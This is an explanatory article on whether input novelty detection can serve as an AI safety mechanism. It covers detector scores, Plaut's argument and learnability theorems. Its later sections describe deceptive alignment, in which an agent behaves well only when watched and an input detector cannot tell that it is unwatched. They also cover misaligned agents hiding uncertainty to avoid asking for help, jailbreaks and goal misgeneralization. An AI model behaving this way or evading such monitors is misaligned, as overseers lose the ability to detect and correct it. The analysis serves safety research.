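# Limits of input novelty detection as a safety mechanism for advanced AI

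## How novelty detection works and the safety argument built on it

Novelty detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system was trained on. A novelty detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The system can then stop, switch to a simpler and safer routine, or call for a person. Banks use programs of this kind to find fraudulent payments, and factories use them to detect machines that are about to fail.

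In AI safety, novelty detection has a more ambitious use. Developers can't test a capable system in every situation it will meet, but they might not have to if the system behaves well in familiar situations and a detector catches unfamiliar ones in time. Researchers disagree about how much developers can rely on a detector for this.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs. For example, developers can train one to label photographs of cats and dogs by giving it many thousands of labeled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the correct ones. These photographs might be mostly of pets, mostly taken in daylight, and include many more spaniels than wolfhounds. The training distribution is this range of inputs and how often each kind appears. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training and those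 in use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the chosen reference distribution, usually the training distribution.

Whether an input counts as out of distribution depends on the reference chosen for comparison. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is out of distribution relative to both the conditions the engineers designed the car for and what the model learned. A rare European sign is within the design conditions, but if only a few training images contain it, the model may never have learned it. It would then be out of distribution relative to what the model learned.

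Unfamiliar inputs also differ in what has changed. Some contain a new kind of object, such as a frog shown to a cat-or-dog classifier, which has no correct answer available (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*). Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the probability p(y | x) of each label y given an input x stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. Adversarial inputs are made by an attacker, who might alter the pixels of a stop-sign photograph until a classifier labels it as some other sign. The alterations can be too small for a person to see (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*), so an adversarial input may look familiar to a human.

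### From training data to an alarm

Engineers usually start building a novelty detector with the same data used to train the system it will monitor. They rarely have examples of the dangerous inputs they hope to catch, so they fit the detector to normal data alone. A guard model differs because it is trained on labelled examples to classify conversations as safe or unsafe.

The fitted description gives any input x a score s(x), which is higher for stranger inputs. The detector flags inputs that score above a threshold τ. To set τ, the engineers choose a false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs they are willing to see flagged, and use familiar inputs held back from training as a stand-in for harmless ones. For example, if they hold back 1,000 inputs and choose a rate of 5%, they set τ so that 50 of those inputs score above it. A system that handles 10,000 familiar inputs a day will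 then raise about 500 false alarms a day, provided that the day's inputs resemble the held-back ones.

The last step is the response. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, write a model that can decline to answer as a function m built from an ordinary predictor h and a rejector r:

m(x) = h(x) if r(x) > 0, and m(x) = ∅ otherwise.

The symbol ∅ means the model gives no prediction. A novelty detector can use r(x) = τ − s(x), which is negative when the score s(x) exceeds the threshold τ. For a system that acts in the world, ∅ means the system abstains by stopping, using a safe fallback or asking for help.

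Detectors with the same false positive rate can differ widely in recall, the share of the inputs they should flag that they do flag. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of whether detectors built on a classifier of small photographs could pick out images of house numbers. With every threshold set to flag 5% of familiar photographs, a simple score from the classifier's output caught 32% of the house numbers. A distance score on the classifier's internal activations caught 55%, and a refined version, which combined several layers and slightly altered each input before scoring it, caught 96%. Engineers who have only familiar data can set the false positive rate, but they cannot measure the recall.

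Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly picked familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

### How detectors score an input

The simplest score comes free with a neural classifier. The network ends by computing one raw number zₖ for each class k, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities by dividing exp(zₖ) by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

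MSP(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x).

A low top probability counts as a sign of novelty, since an input that resembles no class should leave the probability spread out. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that this probability is misleading if taken literally. Its classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits tended to score even higher, so ranking inputs by top probability still helped separate digits from noise, with an AUROC of 90%. Subtler differences were harder to detect. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC for telling newspaper text from weblogs was 61%.

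The distance score of Lee and colleagues looks inside the network instead. Between input and output, a network computes layers of intermediate numbers, its activations. Write f(x) for the activations in one layer. For each class k, the method takes the average activations μₖ over the training examples, and for all classes together it computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

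d²(x) = minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ).

The factor Σ⁻¹ rescales distance by the training data's spread in each direction, so a small step in a direction where the data hardly vary counts for more than a large step in one where they vary a lot. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version with a separate covariance matrix for each class.

A layer with two activations and a single class is enough to see the effect. Let the class average be (5, 5), let each activation have variance 1, and let their covariance be 0.8, so that they usually move together. For an input that differs from the average by a in one activation and by b in the other, the formula becomes

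d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

An input with activations (7, 7) has a = 2 and b = 2, which gives d² = 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4. An input at (6, 4) has a = 1 and b = −1, which gives d² = 3.6 / 0.36 = 10. In straight-line distance, the input at (6, 4) is half as far from the average as the one at (7, 7). Its d² is larger because it breaks the pattern, with one activation above average and the other below. If familiar inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with these parameters, 5% of them have a d² above 5.99, so a detector with a 5% false positive rate would pass the input at (7, 7) and flag the one at (6, 4).

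For text, a common score is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum over i of log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity is 50, as though the model were choosing among 50 equally likely continuations. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for a string of random characters.

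Ensemble disagreement needs several networks. Developers train M of them on the same task from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If pₘ(x) is the probability that network m gives to some label and p̄(x) is the average over the networks, one measure is the variance,

D(x) = (1/M) × the sum over m of (pₘ(x) − p̄(x))².

Plentiful training data push the networks towards the same answer. Where data are scarce, chance differences in training can lead them to different answers. Suppose three networks give a picture probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being a cat. The average is 0.5 and D is about 0.107. If all three had given 0.5, the average would be the same but D would be zero. A blurred picture of a familiar animal would probably produce this second result, because it is hard to label but not new.

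One-class methods drop the labels and learn a boundary around the normal data. In Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), the method that Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*, a neural network φ maps inputs to points, and training pulls the points for normal data into a small sphere around a fixed centre c. The score is the squared distance from that centre:

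s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

To map thousands of normal examples to nearly the same place, the network has to pick out what they have in common, and an input without those features should land further away. One version also learns the sphere's radius R by minimising R² plus a penalty for training points outside the sphere. A setting called ν controls the share of training points that may stay outside, so it acts much like a false positive rate. If training could also move the centre, the network could map every input to a single point and shrink the sphere to nothing. This would satisfy the objective perfectly, but the network could not detect novel inputs. To prevent this, Ruff and colleagues fix the centre in advance and remove certain adjustable constants from the network.

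### From the reject option to AI safety

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a pattern recogniser that can decline to answer, and worked out how its error rate and rejection rate depend on each other. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule using a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a penalty of c, below one half, for declining. Giving the most probable label has an expected penalty of 1 minus that label's probability, so declining has the lower expected penalty whenever that probability is below 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the machine should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

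Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a system has no good way to estimate them far from its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot settle the answer from what it has learned, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike anything in the training data. Work on novelty rejection began to appear in the 1980s. In the 2010s, computer-vision researchers took up a closely related problem called open-set recognition, in which a classifier must sort objects from known classes and reject objects from classes that were not in its training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the now usual name, "out-of-distribution detection", to the 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel.

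In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, brought the problem into AI safety. It gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its work on factory floors and might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that would often perform well when conditions change, and would recognise when it was performing badly so that it could act conservatively or ask a human. They worried most about confident mistakes, because these give nobody a reason to check. They also noted that detection may not be enough, since it may be unclear what to ask in a complicated task, and there may be no time to ask in an emergency.

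In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues compared the future operators of AI systems to the crews of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, who depend on early warning of hazards. They asked for detectors with high recall and few false alarms, because people who hear too many alarms stop responding to them. They also wanted detectors to help guard against deliberate misuse. Developers can more easily block known methods of misuse, which gives people a reason to try new ones. A detector that flags a new kind of input could trigger a fail-safe and pass the case to a human. At the time, detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise.

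Hodge and colleagues review how novelty detection is used in the engineering of cars, robots and ships. Engineers first write down the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. The review recommends stating the detector's job as a measurable requirement, with a maximum false positive rate at a given recall. Several of the scores above are useful at different stages. Maximum softmax probability helps to check data sets and find overconfident models before release, and Mahalanobis distance also helps to spot gradual drift once a system is running. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles good enough for testing and for less critical functions, but not for most safety-critical decisions during operation. Monitors in use have to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as the growth of plants around a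 farm robot. An alarm may call an operator, start a fallback mode with reduced performance, or prompt the developers to retrain the model. In some recent robot designs, a detector compares the present situation with earlier experience, and a large language model then selects the fallback.

### The argument in four premises

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that developers presumably would not release a system that did harm in training, so if it does harm in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. This argument covers both ordinary mistakes and goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

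Plaut considers other remedies and finds each of them incomplete. Training on every possible situation is impractical, and new kinds of situations keep arising after training. Developers also cannot count on systems to behave correctly in new situations, because the training data may not determine what is correct. In Plaut's example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter finds a vase in the way, and nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision would resolve this, but it becomes impractical as the number of systems grows. The remaining option is supervision on request, in which the system detects that it is in an unfamiliar situation, acts cautiously and asks for help. Plaut presents this as one useful approach among several and does not claim that it covers every kind of failure.

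As a case for relying on novelty detection, the argument has four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The system behaves acceptably on familiar inputs. This is a claim about its general record, which developers can estimate by testing it on held-back data. It is false if harmful behaviour is already common there, either because the tests were poor or because the developers saw the problem and released the system anyway.

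2. Dangerous inputs are unfamiliar. A good general record still leaves room for a rare disaster, and this premise says where the disasters lie. It is false if serious harm can follow from inputs that closely resemble the training data. Harmless novelty does not refute it. Hodge and colleagues stress that a system may handle an out-of-distribution input perfectly safely, but such cases make caution more expensive and so bear on the fourth premise.

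3. A detector can recognise them. This is false if dangerous inputs get much the same scores as familiar ones, so that any threshold low enough to catch them also flags a large share of harmless traffic. It is also false if the flag comes only after the damage is done.

4. A safe and affordable response exists. This is false if stopping is itself dangerous, if no fallback works in the new conditions, or if nobody is available who knows the answer. It also fails if the system stops or asks so often that its owners switch the detector off.

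## Arguments over whether unfamiliar inputs are the dangerous ones

A novelty detector can prevent harm only if the harm comes from inputs it counts as new, so its value as a safety mechanism depends on the second premise. Plaut, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argues for this premise in detail in his 2026 research agenda.

### Why harm might follow a change

Some known failures fit Plaut's argument that harm after deployment probably results from a change since training. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, hit a pedestrian, partly because its software could not identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Plaut also includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's refusals. A model that refuses ordinary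 harmful requests may comply with a strangely worded one.

The coffee robot and the vase show why more training of the same kind would not help. Write C for the value of the coffee, and let B be 1 if the robot breaks a vase and 0 if it doesn't. Three possible goals are

R₁ = C − 10B, R₂ = C, R₃ = C + 10B.

A broken vase is bad under R₁, neutral under R₂ and good under R₃. No vase was ever on the counter in training, so B was always 0 and each action scored the same under all three goals. Even a robot that had learned its task perfectly would have no evidence for choosing among them. Developers could add vases to the training data, but the problem would return with the next object they left out.

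Plaut wants the agent to ask a person for the missing information when it is unsure. People may react too slowly to check every action in advance, even with one supervisor for each system, and an AI supervisor might also misjudge new situations. If agents ask only when they need to, one person can supervise many of them. Plaut and his colleagues have also proved theorems about agents that ask for help, which rest on strong assumptions about similarity between situations.

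The vase example shows that a new situation can leave the right action undetermined, but a detector is useful only if new situations also include most of the dangerous ones and are few enough to check. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 situations in a month, of which 2,000 are new in some way. Ten of the 10,000 would lead to harm, and nine of those ten are new, so Plaut's claim holds here. An agent that asked about everything new could avoid nine harmful outcomes, but 1,991 of its 2,000 questions would be about harmless situations. Plaut accepts that requests could overwhelm supervisors once there are too many agents for each person. He answers that, at least in high-stakes work, developers should not deploy agents that they cannot even partially supervise.

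### Harm on familiar inputs

Plaut also lists failures that his argument doesn't cover, including faults that are present in training but too rare for developers to notice. If a fault affects one input in 100,000, a test on 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the system then handles a million inputs a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day, even though the kind of input hasn't changed. Whether a detector would flag those inputs depends on why they are rare. A rare object may well get a high novelty score, but a rare combination of ordinary things, such as a prescription for two common drugs that are dangerous together, might not.

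Harm also arises from interactions between agents that are each safe alone. For example, a hundred trading programs might each have a sensible rule to sell when prices fall by 2%, and each might have encountered such falls many times. If they all sell at once, prices fall again, and every program receives another ordinary fall as input. A detector on any one program's inputs might flag nothing until prices had collapsed. Plaut agrees that a larger number of agents is a kind of distribution shift, but he excludes such cases from his agenda because no single agent has generalised wrongly.

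A distribution can shift without any single input being new. If a pet classifier makes most of its mistakes on wolfhounds, and a wolfhound rescue centre starts to use it, the error rate will jump even though every photograph resembles some of the training examples. Engineers can find this kind of shift by comparing large batches of inputs, but a detector that scores one input at a time has little evidence of it.

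Very small differences between situations may also determine whether harm occurs. Plaut gives the example of a car that comes within inches of a collision. By most measures of distance, this near miss is almost the same as a crash, but only the crash does damage. He regards this as an open problem for theories, including his own, that assume similar situations carry similar risks.

### Unfamiliar in which respect?

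Every input is new in some respect. No two photographs from a moving car match pixel for pixel, and every email arrives at a new time. A detector that counted all such differences would flag everything, so either someone has to decide which differences matter or the system has to learn this.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) separates novelty in the world, in what a system observes, and in how the system classifies what it observes. A world state is novel if it differs enough from earlier world states, and an observation is novel if it differs enough from everything in the system's experience. Imperceptible novelty occurs when the world state is new but the observation resembles earlier ones, as when a thin sheet of ice looks like a wet road. Faux novelty occurs when the world state is familiar but the observation is new, as when mud on the lens makes an ordinary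 road look strange. Ignored novelty occurs when the world state or the observation is new but the system does not classify it as new. Better scoring could reduce ignored novelty, but no score can reveal a difference that the sensors don't record at all.

Whether an input is different enough to count as novel depends on the measure of dissimilarity. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) notes that designers may choose a measure that ignores changes irrelevant to the task. Such a measure would reduce false alarms, but designers must know beforehand which changes are irrelevant. For the coffee robot, they would have to know whether the vase matters, which the training data don't show.

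Detectors built on a trained classifier use its features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that these detectors measure whether an input produces atypical features or an unconfident prediction, not whether it comes from another distribution. The features that separate the classifier's training classes may not separate familiar inputs from new ones. For example, a network that distinguishes cats from dogs by their ears may not represent collars, cages or wounds. The best distance measure also depends on which new inputs will appear, and engineers do not have those inputs when they build the detector.

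Plaut illustrates the difficulty with spots on an X-ray. A spot 3 mm wide and one 3.1 mm wide normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, a measure based on width alone would wrongly treat the two spots as similar. A better encoding would place them far apart, but constructing it requires knowing where the risk rises. Plaut replies that the agent does not need the encoding, only some way to tell that a situation is unfamiliar. He leaves open whether standard detectors measure similarity in a suitable space.

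For language models, it is also unclear which data novelty should be measured against. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining) and then train it further to behave as an assistant (post-training). Plaut points out that a situation can be familiar from pretraining but new relative to post-training. For instance, a model may have processed thousands of stories about blackmail but never been trained in what to do when its own work gives it an opportunity to blackmail someone. A detector that compared inputs with the pretraining text could score this situation as ordinary. Most developers do not release their training data, which is one reason Plaut often uses uncertainty as a substitute for novelty.

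### Looking for ambiguity

Some earlier proposals put less weight on how new an input is and look for cases that the training data leave undecided. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem inductive ambiguity identification. It explains the problem with a parable about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every Soviet tank in its pictures was photographed on a sunny day and every American tank on a cloudy one, so the network learned to measure brightness instead. Taylor and colleagues want a system that would recognise that its data contain no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask about them. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes how a person in the network's place might ask which of the possible categories the other person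 meant, or produce new pictures that would tell the categories apart.

One way to build such a system is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and labels an input only if they all agree. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, and a person supplies the label. Suppose the learner has two hypotheses, that the user cares about the type of tank and that the user cares about brightness. They agree about a Soviet tank in sunshine and an American tank under cloud but disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner outputs ⊥. When the person answers "American", the learner discards the brightness hypothesis.

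Suppose a learner has N hypotheses, each of which gives every input a definite label, and it asks for the correct label only when they disagree. Each answer then eliminates at least one hypothesis. If the correct hypothesis is in the set and the answers are right, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions and makes no mistakes. It can also be more selective than a novelty detector, because it would not ask about a tank in an unfamiliar colour if all the hypotheses agreed that colour was irrelevant.

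This guarantee fails if the correct hypothesis is missing. All the remaining hypotheses could then agree on the wrong label, and the learner would output it without asking. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient KWIK methods were known only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. A variant that tolerates a missing hypothesis may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bayesian classifiers, which assign probabilities to different settings of their own parameters, have a similar weakness. They can represent uncertainty about whether brightness matters only if they have a variable for whether it does.

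Taylor and colleagues also discuss conservative concepts, which concern the things a system makes. Suppose developers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then tell it to make screwdrivers. If the system looks for the cheapest object its classifier will accept, it may produce an extremely tiny one. Its concept of a screwdriver should exclude such oddities without becoming so narrow that only the original 10,000 screwdrivers qualify. One suggestion is to accept only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers, and another is to use anomaly detection to remove the strange ones. But Taylor and colleagues warn that an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it, may have adversarial examples of its own, which are weird objects that it treats as matching the training data. This is a particular problem with a capable system, because a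 search for anything that passes the test can find the objects that the test wrongly accepts.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls a related problem model splintering. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI whose reward comes from pictures of people, with "happy" written on the pictures of smiling people and "sad" on the others. At first the expression and the word always go together, so the AI doesn't need to distinguish them. Once it can change the words, it produces pictures of unsmiling people with "happy" written on them. The original reward now has two natural interpretations, which lead to different actions. Armstrong thinks such moments are good times for an AI to act conservatively or ask people what they meant.

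A concept can splinter into conflicting interpretations without any new kind of input. Suppose a program is instructed to send special offers to "customers", and after months of processing the same sort of records it infers that some accounts belong to children. The instruction is now ambiguous, because "customers" may or may not include them. A novelty detector that checks incoming records would miss this change, but a test for disagreement between interpretations could catch it.

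### Shutting down outside the training distribution

*Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* is a LessWrong forum discussion about whether an AI system could lose its intended goal in new conditions but keep its skills. It starts from an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors. He argued that a part of a network that never does anything during training can't be intelligent, so competent but harmful behaviour must use parts that were already active in training. The person who opened the discussion asked whether a system too far from its training data to be aligned would also be unable to act intelligently. If so, very unfamiliar inputs would lead to blunders, and the system could skilfully pursue a wrong goal only on inputs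 closer to its training data.

Others rejected this conjecture. One reply was that the same machinery may keep working in new conditions, with no guarantee that it still serves the same goal. Another was that a system's skills and good behaviour both rely on abstractions that may fail outside the training data, and that those behind the good behaviour may fail first.

One participant thought there was a simple solution: shut the system down whenever its inputs leave the training distribution. An autoencoder would compress each input x and produce a reconstruction x̂. A possible score is

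s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²,

and a score above the threshold would trigger a controlled stop. In the participant's example, a factory robot drops a part and opens an emergency exit while trying to retrieve it. Daylight, sky and buildings are unlike anything in the factory, so the reconstruction is poor and a simpler controller brings the robot to a halt.

The main objection was that a dangerous situation may be easy to compress. For example, the factory might install a new machine with some AI of its own. The robot has never worked alongside another AI system and might now pursue the wrong goal. Yet the machine may look and move enough like older equipment for the autoencoder to reconstruct it well, which keeps the score low. More training data would not necessarily help. Even if the data cover the compressed representations thoroughly, the autoencoder may give the new situation the same representation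 as a familiar one that calls for different behaviour.

The proposer responded with a second test. The system would predict its next observations, compare them with what its sensors recorded, and add up the errors over time. If the total was much higher than in simulation, it would stop. The proposer was unsure how best to add up the errors, but the test could help if the new machine did something surprising. A more basic limit is that prediction error measures only how well a system anticipates events. A robot with the wrong goal may correctly predict the result of an action that nobody wants. The proposer also suggested adding surprising examples to the training data, but saw that doing this automatically could undo the protection. A robot could leave the factory in stages, freezing at each new scene until it had trained on it. People would therefore have to approve the updates.

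### When the change is an end to supervision

One of the most important changes for a highly capable system, the move from supervised to unsupervised work, may barely alter its input. Plaut defines alignment by behaviour, so he describes deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only under supervision, as a failure to generalise across this change. The agent might receive the same request, files and tools in both settings, and the only difference might be that nobody will read the logs. This is a distribution shift, but a detector that compares whole inputs might give it almost no weight, even though the agent's behaviour could depend on it entirely. Developers could tell the detector which tasks no one will review, but if it flagged all of them, people would have to provide the constant supervision that Plaut hopes to avoid.

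An agent that behaves well only under supervision also has little reason to ask for help. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He replies that he intends his approach as part of the training process, which may continue during use, and not as a monitor for catching misaligned agents after release. Developers would design the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, which would give it an incentive to ask for help in learning that objective.

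The reply answers the objection but limits what the method can do. If the training works, the agent asks because it does not yet know what people want. If the training instead leaves it with a settled wrong goal, it has no uncertainty about that goal to report, so the method provides no independent check. Developers could add a detector that does not rely on the agent's cooperation, but a detector that examines only inputs would still struggle to tell whether a task is being watched. Some researchers therefore look for unusual mechanisms inside the network.

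## What can be proved about detecting novelty and asking for help

Mathematics can settle part of this disagreement because a theorem's assumptions must be explicit. Researchers have mostly studied two problems. In the detection problem, a program trained only on familiar data must learn to recognise unfamiliar data. In the action problem, an agent can already recognise unfamiliar situations and must stay safe without forever asking for help or standing idle. Neither problem has a general solution, but both can be solved under assumptions about how similar inputs behave. The remaining dispute is whether those assumptions hold.

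### Detection from familiar data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm with enough familiar data can always learn to detect novel inputs. The learner receives examples from a familiar distribution. In use, a share α of its inputs comes from a novel distribution, of which it has no examples. Suppose there is only one familiar class, so that a detector h can make only two kinds of mistake. Write R_in(h) for the share of familiar inputs it flags and R_out(h) for the share of novel inputs it passes. Its overall risk is

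R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

Detection is called learnable here if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the best achievable risk as the sample grows. The risk must approach that limit at the same rate for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration, and for every α.

Fang and colleagues found a condition that any learnable case must meet:

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out,

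where each minimum is over all available detectors (strictly, it is an infimum, the value they can approach). The condition can fail when the two distributions overlap. Let familiar inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and novel ones evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. A detector that accepts everything has R_in = 0, and one that flags everything has R_out = 0, so the right-hand side is 0. But any single detector has to do something with the inputs between 0.5 and 1, which make up half of each distribution. If it accepts them, its risk is at least 0.5α, and if it flags them, its risk is at least 0.5(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the best possible risk is 0.25.

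The learner can't find the best compromise, because its data contain no information about α. If it flags a share q of the overlap, its risk is about 0.5q when nearly all inputs are familiar and at least 0.5(1 − q) when nearly all are novel. The two risks add up to at least about 0.5, so they can't both be close to zero, however much data the learner has. Therefore, no algorithm can learn detection for all possible pairs of distributions unless the available detectors are trivial. A detector also faces overlap when its sensors miss the relevant difference, as when thin ice looks like a wet road.

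In ordinary learning, a class of classifiers is learnable if it has a finite VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "positive above this threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. Fang and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension is not enough to make novelty detection learnable, even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Their proof needs two mild conditions: at least one available detector must flag any given input as novel, and there must be no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept as familiar.

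Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a stronger version that places no restriction on the detectors. Suppose familiar inputs fill the line from 0 to 1 except for one tiny gap, and every novel input falls at a single point in that gap. A sample of 1,000 familiar inputs leaves about 1,000 gaps by chance, and the learner cannot determine from the sample which one contains the real gap. If it accepts the points between its samples, it may pass every novel input, but if it flags them, it flags nearly all future familiar inputs. For any algorithm, there is some pair of distributions on which the expected risk is at least α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are novel. When α is 10%, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of accepting everything.

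The same proof disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the class of detectors is learnable in the ordinary sense and always contains a nearly perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample is the class of detectors that accept everything between 0 and 1 except one point. This class has a VC dimension of only 1 and contains a perfect detector for every case in their construction, but no algorithm can find that detector from familiar data.

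### Conditions that make detection possible

Fang and colleagues studied detectors built on standard neural networks, including those that use the maximum softmax probability. They proved that when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The set of possible digital images is finite but very large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits.

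A more useful condition is that every novel input lies further than τ from every familiar one, and that the engineers know τ. Garov and Chaudhuri analyse a simple detector that accepts an input if it is within τ of some training example and flags it otherwise. It never accepts a novel input, but it can still flag familiar inputs in regions where it has no examples, so the question is how many examples it needs to cover the familiar region.

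To count them, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the region into cubes with side τ/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. Opposite corners of such a cube are exactly τ apart, so one example anywhere in a cube makes the detector accept the whole cube. If no two familiar inputs are more than R apart, the number of cubes is less than

M = (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ.

With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, M is 800 in two dimensions and about 10¹⁸ in ten. Their argument implies that about 155,000 examples in two dimensions, or nearly 10²¹ in ten, are enough for a detector that, with 95% confidence, flags no more than 5% of familiar inputs. Fewer may be enough, but the guarantee becomes weak when inputs have many independent features.

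If the size of the familiar region is unknown, the detector can still learn, but no amount of data fixed in advance is enough for every case. Detection is also learnable without a required distance between familiar and novel inputs, as long as the two don't overlap and one of their distributions has a density that changes only gradually. Gradual change prevents a dense cluster of novel inputs from sitting right beside familiar ones or in a tiny gap between them.

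In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) later adapted the theory to the metrics researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors. They again proved several impossibility theorems and found that some of their conditions may not hold in practice.

All these impossibility results concern the worst case, in which the novel distribution may be whichever one the algorithm handles badly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better on benchmarks partly because nobody chooses the test data to make them fail. This is a reasonable answer to the worst-case results for accidents such as bad weather or a broken sensor, but it is less reassuring for attacks, where someone looks for inputs that the detector handles badly.

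### Why a perfect model of the data is not enough

Many detectors estimate a probability density, the amount of probability per unit of length or volume, and flag inputs where it is low. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that exact estimates would not eliminate these detectors' failures, because density depends on how engineers choose to describe the input.

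Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides x of up to 1 metre, and the density of side lengths is p(x) = 0.5 + x. Tile A has a side of 0.2 metres and tile B a side of 0.8 metres. Their densities are 0.7 and 1.3, so A is the more unusual tile. Now suppose the factory records area instead, z = x². Nothing is lost, because anyone can recover the side from the area. The density of the new description follows from the change-of-variables formula,

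p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|, where dz/dx = 2x.

For tile A this gives 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, and for tile B it gives 1.3 / 1.6, or about 0.81, so B is now the more unusual tile. A detector that flags densities below 1 would flag A if the factory measured sides and B if it measured areas. Squaring raises the density of small values by pushing them together and lowers the density of large values by spreading them apart.

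Squares are only one example of this reversal. Le Lan and Dinh proved that, under mild conditions, engineers could re-describe the data without losing information so that the densities match almost any score they choose. In two or more dimensions, engineers could also swap the densities of one normal and one abnormal input without changing the overall distribution. So requiring the data to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't help.

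They also built an example from coloured pixels. Most of the pixels are shades of black, a few are white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger than the white pixels are, so the two have equal density, and a perfect density model would flag only the dark grey pixels.

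The theorem rules out a guarantee from density alone. It does not imply that every density-based detector fails, since engineers rarely choose a description to mislead a detector, and some descriptions work well. The theorem doesn't apply directly to text, which consists of discrete tokens, although Le Lan and Dinh note that probabilities there depend on similar choices, such as how to split words into tokens. Distances also change with the description, so the gap τ in the previous results depends on the chosen features as much as on the world.

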